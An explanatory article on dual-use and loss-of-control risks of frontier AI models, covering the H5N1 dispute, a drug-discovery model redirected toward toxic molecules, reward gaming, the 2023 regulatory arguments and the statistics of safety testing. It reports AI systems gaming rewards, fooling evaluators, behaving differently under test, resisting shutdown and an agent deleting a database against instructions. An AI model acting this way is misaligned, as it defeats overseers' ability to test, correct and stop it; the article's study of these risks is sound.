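# Dual-use and loss-of-control risks in developing frontier AI models for open-ended domains without adequate oversight

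## What dual use, loss of control and open-ended domains mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They converse, write computer code and summarise research, and with the right software they carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Because the term is relative to current technology, a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026.

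Two 2023 publications define "frontier AI" slightly differently. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, whether or not anyone has found such abilities in them. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, defines it only by comparison with other models, without reference to danger. The UK definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require settling first whether a model is dangerous, which is usually the point in dispute.

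The UK paper also described the dangers of harmful use of the models' abilities and loss of human control over them. It said developers find it hard to rule out either danger because the models work in "open-ended domains".

### How developers make a frontier model, and where harm can occur

Developers first gather text, images and code from across the internet and clean them. At this stage they can remove some of the material that contains dangerous knowledge. During pretraining, which comes next, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) over billions or trillions of examples. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by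 more than 100 independent experts.

The model acquires whatever abilities help it predict text, which can include skill in virology or hacking even though nothing in this procedure targets them. Developers can forecast its average prediction error quite well from the amount of data and computing power, but they can't forecast which abilities will come with a lower error, or identify them afterwards by inspecting hundreds of billions of parameters. A model that sits unused on a server harms nobody. The risks at this stage are that it has abilities nobody has looked for and that someone steals it.

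Next, developers train the raw model to follow instructions. They start with worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for scoring well. The score may come from people's ratings of its answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. At this stage, developers also train models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

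A different problem can arise here because the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. Nobody can write down "be helpful and honest" as a formula. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so completely that a system pursuing it does what the developer meant, and it has no general solution. Reward hacking occurs when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

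A system can learn the wrong goal even when its score rewards the right behavior. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place and ignored the coin. Both experiments produced misalignment, a difference between the goals a system acts on and those its developers intended. "Goal" here refers to a pattern in the system's behavior and does not imply consciousness or desire.

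Developers also connect models to other software to build agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. When a model only produces text, a person has to act on it, but an agent's mistakes take effect directly. This can also happen during training or testing if the computers used can connect to outside machines.

In internal deployment, a company puts a model to work for its own staff before releasing it, and sometimes without ever releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out internal deployment as an area where policymakers and the public have especially little information about how companies use and safeguard their models. Yet an internal agent may have access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power, and it may be helping to build its successor.

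Companies release models in two main ways. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, which allows the company to monitor use and withdraw access. Alternatively, it can publish the parameters, making the model "open-weight", so that anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. In either case, the model's abilities may keep growing after release, since better tools and a little extra training can add to them cheaply.

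Most misuse by outsiders can happen only after a model is released or stolen, but a misaligned agent can cause harm before then. A safety rule that applies only on the day of release is therefore reasonably timed for misuse but may come too late to prevent loss of control.

### Dual use

Knowledge or ability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. For example, much of a virologist's skill lies in working out why an experiment failed. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A team developing a vaccine would want such help, and so might someone trying to produce a dangerous virus without years of laboratory practice.

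The 94% figure measures ability on a test, not how many more people could make a weapon, which also takes equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Estimating that number requires knowing the uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other tools they have, such as web search. Uplift is hard to measure because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. So researchers often substitute a harmless task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that the result also applies to the harmful one.

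In computer security the two uses are even closer together. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, planted flaws in real software. One AI system found 77% of them without human help, as well as flaws that nobody had planted. The same list of flaws can help a maintainer repair the software or a criminal break into it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that automated searching might eventually favour defence if defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Whether they do depends on people and organisations at least as much as on the model. The condition is also harder to meet in biology, where the counterpart of a patch is a vaccine or a drug.

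A developer cannot remove a dual-use ability without also losing its benefits. Refusing dangerous requests works only to the extent that the developer can tell them from legitimate ones, and a question about a failed experiment may read the same whether a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm asks it.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside effective human control and that regaining control is hard or impossible. It has two forms.

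In passive loss of control, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than staff, better at the job, or already used by competitors. Each handover may be sensible at the time. But as production comes to depend on systems that few people understand, taking the decisions back becomes harder and riskier, and society may change in ways that nobody chose. The UK government compared this with climate change, where many people can see the problem and still find it difficult to stop.

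In the active form, a system's own actions reduce human control, such as concealing what it is doing, copying itself to other machines or resisting shutdown. The two forms can combine, since a system that already runs important processes has less control left to take from people.

Active loss of control requires an AI system to have both a tendency to undermine human control and the ability to succeed when people try to stop it. The tendency could come from a person's instructions or from misalignment. The misaligned goal need not involve power. Many different goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interrupt the system, so a capable system that consistently pursues its goal might resist interruption without being told to. A system that has the ability but not the tendency does not pose this risk. Neither does a chatbot that writes threats to a user, as an early version of one leading product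 did, as long as it has no means of carrying them out.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third condition to these two, which is that someone must have deployed the system with the access and permissions to do damage. An agent with a cloud-computing account might be able to start new servers, for example, while a customer-service chatbot cannot. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for active loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first.

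Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no common one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argued that, under this wording, loss of control could be said to happen already, whenever a system cheats on a test instead of doing the task. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* excludes such cases because it requires "no clear path to regaining control".

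To address this, they distinguished three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government risk assessment. The scheme is more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios they found in the literature were specific enough to put a dollar figure on, and they used that same figure to estimate both how severe an event was and how hard it was to interrupt.

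The vocabulary does help classify a case they mention, in which a coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. This was a deviation but not loss of control as defined above, because people could still stop the system.

### Open-ended domains

An open-ended domain, unlike a closed one, is a field of tasks whose possible inputs, outputs and uses cannot be listed in advance. Conversation and programming are the standard examples.

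Take a program that sorts pictures of handwritten digits. It has ten labels, so it has ten possible outputs. Now take a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that writes a reply 100 tokens long, which is a short paragraph. There are 50,000 choices for the first token, 50,000 for the second and so on, which gives

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470

possible replies. A tester who had read a billion replies a second since the beginning of the universe would have read fewer than 10^27 of them. Faster computers will not close a gap of that size. Nobody can make such a system safe by going through its outputs one at a time.

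Most of the 10^470 strings are gibberish that a trained model will practically never produce. But even with only two sensible continuations at each step, about 10^30 replies remain, which is too many to test one by one. A great many of these say the same thing in different words, so a tester may learn about millions of replies from a few. This depends on the model behaving similarly in cases that look similar to people. It often does, but the UK government pointed out that changes people consider unimportant can have large effects on an AI system's behaviour, and that extrapolating reliably from the cases tested to the rest was an open problem.

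Whether a domain is open-ended depends on how well developers can foresee the consequences of a system's outputs, not on the sheer number of possible inputs. The UK paper's glossary defines open-ended domains by a set of possible states and inputs too large for developers to test in full. Taken literally, that would include the digit sorter. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take about 10^1888 forms, far more than the number of short replies the language model can give, and the sorter will misread some of them. But its domain is closed because it can only output one of ten digits. If those digits are used only to route letters to towns, an engineer can think through the consequences of every possible mistake before switching the machine on. A language model's output may be medical advice or a working program, and its consequences depend on who reads it or where it runs.

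An open-ended system, as distinct from an open-ended domain, keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. A chatbot works in an open-ended domain even if it never produces anything new in that sense.

### Oversight

Oversight is the ability of people inside or outside the developer to test what a model can do, see what it is doing, and correct or stop it.

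A developer's staff can read the records of an agent's actions and its chain of thought, though the chain of thought is informative only if it reflects what the agent goes on to do. Regulators rely on what companies disclose, which is why Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration, reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

Tests in an open-ended domain can cover only a sample of possible tasks. Testers give a model dangerous or revealing tasks and judge from the results what it might do elsewhere. Many developers have tied decisions to such tests by setting capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A more demanding approach is to ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to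 go ahead.

Stopping an AI system may mean halting a training run, cutting off an agent's access or withdrawing a product. This is easiest while one company holds the only copy of the model, and it is no longer possible once the weights are openly released. Under passive loss of control, people can still stop the system, but doing so has become too disruptive.

The following argument is, in outline, the one the UK government made in 2023. Frontier models work in open-ended domains, so nobody can check in advance everything they will do or everything people will do with them. People can use some of their abilities to do serious harm as well as good, and future systems may have abilities that let them escape human control. Safety standards are immature, and competing developers have too little reason to pay for precautions when much of the damage would fall on others. Continuing to develop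 such models without adequate oversight therefore risks severe harm that nobody foresees or can stop.

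## Before 2023: two separate worries

Concerns about dual use and loss of control developed in different fields. Biologists and arms-control officials asked whether results that help doctors might also help an attacker. Machine-learning researchers asked why systems trained to maximize a score so often do so in ways nobody wanted. Unlike misuse, a badly stated goal can do damage even if everyone involved means well.

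### The H5N1 dispute

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported altering the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Such work might help officials spot dangerous mutations in wild birds, but it might also help someone start a pandemic. Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes in its account of the press reaction.

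The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both before publication. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, mainly because the benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring did not justify the risk of misuse, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board had no legal power to enforce this advice. In March 2012, after both teams had revised their papers, it reversed its recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Meanwhile, 39 influenza researchers, including members of both teams, had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the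 pause lasted about a year.

By the time the board met, the altered viruses existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference, so the only decision left was how widely to share the details.

The rules that followed moved the decision earlier, to when a scientist applies for funding. A US policy of March 2012 required extra review of federally funded work if it involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and was likely to have any of seven listed effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. A 2013 framework for H5N1 research added conditions that every project had to meet, including that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because studying a virus that would never appear outside the laboratory protects people from little except the laboratory's own failures.

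Those failures got more attention in 2014, when leading US government laboratories reported several accidents, including one in which staff contaminated a mild flu culture with H5N1. One group of scientists then called for curbs on creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and that nobody could accurately assess its benefits in advance, since results are often unexpected. That October the government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

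The current US policy, dated 20 July 2026, relies much less on lists. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that it bars federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and either seeks outcomes such as greater transmissibility or runs a substantial risk of them. This covers agents that nobody thought to list, but it also makes it harder for scientists to know beforehand which experiments break the rule. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, said the policy could turn out both too loose and too strict, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects on hold since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

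The policy works by withholding federal money. Stopping such research everywhere in the United States would take new legislation, as Jones Day (2026) notes. Rules that depend on research grants would do little about frontier AI models, because private companies develop most of them with their own money.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

A Swiss government laboratory asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company that uses AI for drug discovery, to speak at a 2021 arms-control conference about how someone might misuse its technology. The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them by their predicted properties, rewarding useful biological activity and penalizing toxicity. For the talk, the company changed the software to reward toxicity instead. The company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

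In under six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the process "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

The team did not make or test any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are a model's predictions, and some may be wrong. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy enough to stop before narrowing down the list by computer. The experiment also did not address how anyone would produce a substance in quantity or deliver it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in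 practice. She thought it was too early to regulate on this evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, called the experiment a wake-up call, but added that known chemical weapons remain easier to make than new ones because methods already exist. They were unlikely to have been hostile to the project, since they worked with the laboratory that organised the conference and Invernizzi was an author of both papers. The experiment is good evidence that a helpful system can be easy to redirect. It did not measure uplift, which researchers began studying for language models in 2024.

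In the H5N1 case, a government board had debated what to leave out. Here, the researchers themselves withheld details of their method, and the journal's editors and reviewers then cut more, according to Ekins's slides for a later talk, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In the slides, he also asked whether the work should have been done at all and called for oversight of dual-use research done entirely on computers. The 2026 US policy only partly meets that call. It sets up a group of government agencies to monitor AI in biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

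### The specification problem

Machine-learning researchers came to the problem of control through ordinary engineering failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They thought it more productive to discuss practical problems than superintelligent machines, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as their example.

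Suppose the robot's only reward is for moving a box across the room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. A simple penalty for any change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then try to stop other people from changing anything. If the robot is instead rewarded for seeing no mess, it could earn the reward by switching off its camera.

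More training would not fix these faults, since the robot would already be doing what the objective rewards. Amodei and colleagues expected such accidents to matter more as developers deployed more autonomous systems in "open-domain situations".

In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a real example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

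DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed which behaviour was best. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. Developers now use human feedback routinely, but the experiment with human evaluators showed that this feedback is also a proxy.

Digital evolution has the same difficulty without reinforcement learning. It copies programs, changes the copies at random and keeps those that do best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such experiments. In one, researchers tested GenProg, a program-repair tool, on a faulty program for sorting numbers. GenProg favoured versions that passed more tests, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which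 passed because an empty list contains no numbers out of order.

In the other case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the organism's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that raised their copying speed only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

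These programs could not plan or deceive. The test removed programs that copied quickly while being measured, and left those that copied quickly only at other times. A safety test used to decide which systems to keep can likewise favour systems that pass, whether or not they are safe.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions to a call for anecdotes, so the collection can't show how often such failures occur. The researchers caught the failures they reported, and better tests eventually led GenProg to working repairs. That is reassuring for a sorting program that someone can inspect and run again, but less so for a system whose first serious mistake does lasting harm. It is also less reassuring for a system built to keep producing new things, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) discusses.

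The boat, the sorting program and the digital organisms could all behave in many different ways, and each was judged by an incomplete measure of success. Counting targets might be a good way to reward racing if the boat could only follow the course forwards. It failed because the boat could also turn round and stay in a lagoon.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper from 2022, puts this in mathematical terms. Let P(a) be the average proxy score that a system earns by following strategy a, and let T(a) be how well that strategy serves the true goal. The proxy is hackable if there are two strategies, a and b, for which

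P(b) > P(a) but T(b) < T(a).

A proxy score is flawed if switching from one strategy to another can raise the score while making the real result worse. The paper proves that if a system can follow any strategy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy avoids this flaw only in trivial cases, such as a score that never changes. If the system has only a finite set of strategies, useful proxies without the flaw can exist. The theorem explains why a measure that works in a narrow setting may stop working once the system has more freedom, but it doesn't show that training will find the bad strategy or that the damage will be large.

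The drug-discovery experiment also used an incomplete measure. Its software searched for molecules that a model predicted to be toxic, and such a search can find molecules the model wrongly rates as toxic along with real poisons. This specification problem would be an obstacle for someone hoping to misuse the system.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give people information, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm. This is reasonable for accidents, since a person can check the output before acting on it, but less reasonable for misuse, where that person wants to do harm.

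In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest version. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company feared people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. The ability that worried OpenAI, writing fluent text, also made the model useful for prose, poetry and programming, so there was no counterpart to the 15 agents on the US government's list.

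OpenAI released GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. Outside partners studied the model in the meantime.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the decision set off a debate, though some still recommend releasing models in stages. The developer usually chooses who gets early access, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned that auditors might fear losing that access if they shared unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board choose the auditors instead. It also conceded that a staged release may not reveal every possible use. The method also depends on keeping the unreleased model secure. When Stability AI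 tried a similar approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, the model's weights leaked within 12 days.

OpenAI found "minimal evidence of misuse" of GPT-2 and gave this as one of its reasons for publishing the model's two largest versions. The finding is hard to interpret because the fears may have been exaggerated, the delay in publishing may have helped prevent misuse, GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be worth misusing, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

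## 2023: the argument about open-ended domains is put together

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it couldn't tell in advance what people would do with a system that writes text. By 2023 developers were offering far more capable models to the public, and two publications based a general argument on the same difficulty. In July Anderljung and colleagues examined why frontier models would be hard to regulate, and in October the UK government examined, among other things, why they are hard to make safe.

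### Three problems for a regulator

Many AI rules at the time applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Such rules work if a regulator knows where a system will be used. Anderljung and colleagues argued that this is hard to know for a frontier model. They described three problems: unexpected capabilities, deployment safety and proliferation.

As models grow, particular skills can improve suddenly. Several language models could not unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi until they passed a certain size. Some researchers dispute whether these jumps are real. Even if they aren't real, a developer will notice only the skills that somebody thought to test.

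Abilities also keep turning up after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at many problems. Failures can turn up late too. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found a meaningless string of letters that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying "You have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. They were more worried that dangerous behaviour might first emerge "in the wild", because models are known to behave differently in testing and in use.

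Deployment safety means preventing harm once people are using a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but determined users have found ways around this. Developers also can't know while building a model whether a company or a propagandist will use its skill at persuasion.

Proliferation is a problem because a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to run. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later work suggested that the copy fell short of ChatGPT. Even when a company has kept its weights secret, competitors have commonly matched its results within a year or two.

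These problems make one another worse. A developer can't design a specific safeguard against an ability it hasn't found, and by the time it learns that it shouldn't have released a model, someone may already have copied it.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that nobody could reliably predict which model would be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, so regulators should assume that the next generation might be. They did not claim that the models of 2023 already were. They proposed safety standards and outside scrutiny, with government licences only for the riskiest activities. A licence to release a model might come too late, since thieves could steal it or the developer could use it internally before release. They compared such models with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for test flights. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI,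 Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they acknowledged that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead.

Their proposals did not cover narrow systems such as the drug-discovery software that suggested toxic molecules. Someone who builds a model to find poisons knows its purpose, and so is easier to hold liable than the developer of a general-purpose model, who may not know that it can also find them.

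### Open-ended domains in the UK paper

The UK government published its discussion paper to prepare for the AI Safety Summit. The paper concentrated on evidence for risks, so it is not a balanced survey, and it did not state government policy. It listed six "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can worsen several dangers at once. These were the difficulty of designing safe models for open-ended domains, weak methods of evaluation, poor tracking of how people use models, a lack of safety standards, weak incentives, and a market concentrated in a few companies.

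The paper first argued that the complexity of open-ended domains makes it hard both to design a safe system and to check every use of it afterwards.

The design difficulty is again the specification problem. A programmer specifies in code what a payroll program should do with each kind of input, but the developer of a frontier model can convey the desired behaviour only indirectly, so the model learns it only approximately. The UK government added that even a technical solution would not settle whose preferences to use, because people's values differ widely.

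Approximate learning matters most in situations unlike the training data, where AI systems frequently fail. The paper noted that thousands of publications on this weakness had not solved it for any kind of machine-learning model. One of its references describes attacks that beat superhuman programs at the board game Go, which has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves at each turn, so systems can be unreliable even outside open-ended domains. A Go program that fails can only lose a game, but nobody can put a similar limit on the consequences of a wrong answer from a model that writes software for hospitals and banks.

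One way to reduce the danger is to restrict what the model can output, for instance to text from a limited vocabulary. The UK government responded that a restricted model performs worse and so may not be competitive, and that AI systems often use whatever outputs they have in ways their designers did not expect.

It gave three examples of such surprises. A program that turned one image into another learned to hide information about the original in a pattern that people could hardly see. A simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, instead moved between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, produced something closer to an antenna, which picked up signals from its surroundings.

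None of these systems could do much. The robot hand could only move, but its movements fooled the people judging it. So a short list of permitted outputs is not enough, and designers also need to understand what each output can do in its surroundings. When they do, as with the digit sorter, restriction works. The reply about competitiveness is weaker as a technical argument, because anyone who makes it accepts that a restricted model might be safer. It shows only that a company may lose customers by selling a restricted model, which is a problem of incentives.

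### The other risk factors

In principle, evaluators could make up for imperfect design by inspecting the finished model. But according to the UK government, efforts to work out how a model functions from its parameters had by 2023 explained only a small fraction of behaviours, in models much smaller than those in use. Mathematical proofs could guarantee that some systems would not react to small changes in an input. But proving that a model behaves as expected in general requires first specifying which differences between inputs matter to people, which is another version of the specification problem. Evaluators could therefore only observe how a model responded to a sample of inputs, and there were no established standards for doing so.

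A company can keep testing a model after release only if it can see what users do, and it rarely can once an open-weight or stolen model runs on other people's machines. The paper also noted that governments had little capacity of their own to check models.

The UK government compared the incentives around AI with those around carbon emissions. A company that pollutes bears only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to stop. Similarly, the harm from a serious AI failure may fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Competition further weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company that adopts strict precautions alone may fall behind. Leading developers have since published frameworks that tie precautions to dangerous capabilities, but each company writes its own framework and can relax it.

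Market concentration fits less easily into the list. The paper mainly warned that a few dominant companies would leave users with less choice and less say over their data. But a regulator might find three companies easier to supervise than thirty, and fewer competitors could race less.

### How the paper linked these factors to the dangers

In biology and chemistry, the models of 2023 had some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments, and could direct laboratory robots when connected to them. They could also operate specialised protein-design software and make it easier for non-specialists to use. Open-endedness adds to the risk here because the makers of the protein software and the language model may each test their own product carefully without examining what the two can do together. The UK government nevertheless judged that existing systems had only a limited effect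 on biological and chemical security, because new laboratory work still faced significant barriers.

The link to cyber attack is more direct, since writing code was one of the paper's examples of an open-ended domain. Models were already saving skilled attackers time, but they often made things up, which limited how much they helped. The UK government was unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. It thought defence might lag at first, because finding and repairing flaws automatically could require much more capable AI than existed then.

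The specification problem matters for active loss of control because a misaligned system may tend to reduce human control. The UK government cited studies of persuasion and deception as evidence on whether systems would be able to do so. In one, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one side, and their opinions later moved towards that side. In another, larger models lied more persuasively in a simple game. No system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, although agents could perform some of the necessary tasks.

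These studies measure separate skills. If a model shifts opinions when an experimenter sets it up to do so, the result shows that it can persuade, but not what it would try to achieve if left alone. Most of the laboratory evidence on unintended goals came from much simpler systems, such as the agent that ignored the coin.

Passive loss of control depends more on incentives and on people trusting AI systems too much. The paper cited a Deloitte survey in which 43% of people who had used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct.

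### The argument in steps

Neither publication sets out the argument in numbered steps, but together they support this version:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the tasks, inputs and uses of a frontier model.
2. Developers can therefore teach it what they want only approximately, and can test only a sample of what it may do.
3. Some of the abilities and behaviours outside that sample are seriously dangerous.
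4. Developers have too little reason to find and fix them, and outsiders cannot see enough to do it for them.
5. Severe failures may therefore appear first in the world and not in a test.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't hold equally for every product built on one. For example, when a library uses a model only to sort its catalogue under fixed headings, the domain is nearly closed.

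Nobody can list everything a new driver will meet on the road either, and an examiner sees perhaps forty minutes of driving before granting a licence. Society accepts this because examiners have long experience of how human drivers go wrong, and because a bad driver controls only one car. Developers have much less experience of how a new model goes wrong, and the same model may be running in millions of conversations at once.

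The second premise contains two claims. The first, that developers teach models only approximately, is well supported, but approximate teaching is often good enough and becomes dangerous only if the errors are serious. The second claim, about testing, can be made more precise.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers choose n uses at random. The chance that they see no failure at all is

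(1 − p)^n.

To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no test has failed. If a model passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests would not show it. Testers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses.

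The formula does not include the number of possible inputs. A random sample of 10,000 is as informative about a model with 10^470 possible replies as about one with a million, just as an opinion poll of a given size works about equally well in a small country and a large one. The size of an open-ended domain therefore doesn't prevent testing by sampling.

The formula requires the tests to be a random sample of actual use, which is very difficult to get in an open-ended domain. Before release, there is no use to sample. After release, people invent new uses, connect new tools and sometimes search deliberately for inputs that make the model fail. A developer can draw tests from last month's conversations, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker will try next month.

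Even a perfectly random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose the model always fails on one particular kind of request, which makes up one use in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 uses would contain no such request about 90% of the time, but a billion uses would contain about 10,000 of them. That many wrong dates in history essays would be tolerable, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon might be too many.

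Testers don't have to sample at random. Experts looking for a particular danger can find in a day what 10,000 ordinary conversations would miss. This is probably the best available answer to the sampling problem, but it gives up the statistical guarantee. If the experts find nothing, no formula can turn that result into a failure rate, so readers have to judge how hard and how cleverly the experts looked. The statistical guarantee also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see, which the people judging the robot hand did not.

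### From untested to dangerous

Most of the abilities that nobody has tested a model for are harmless, such as writing a sonnet on an obscure subject. The third premise, that something dangerous lies outside the tests, therefore doesn't follow from the first two. Open-endedness explains why a clean test result can't rule out a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger exists.

That evidence has to come from other studies, which measure uplift in the case of misuse, and ability and tendency in the case of active loss of control. In 2023 there was fragmentary evidence on ability and very little on the tendencies of frontier models.

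Testers can also look for dangers they already know about, so tests can cover biological weapons and hacking. The premise is most convincing for dangers that nobody has thought of, and for systems that behave well only while being tested. Ofria's digital organisms behaved this way even though they could not plan. In 2023 it was not known whether frontier models would do the same.

The fourth premise, about incentives and visibility, is plausible but had little direct evidence behind it. The UK government cited news reports of the rivalry between Microsoft and Google, which show that the companies were in a hurry but not how much they were spending on safety. Companies do have reasons to prevent many failures, since an email assistant that leaks messages will soon lose users. The incentive is weakest where the damage falls on strangers or is too large for the company ever to pay for, and these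 are the cases that matter most here.

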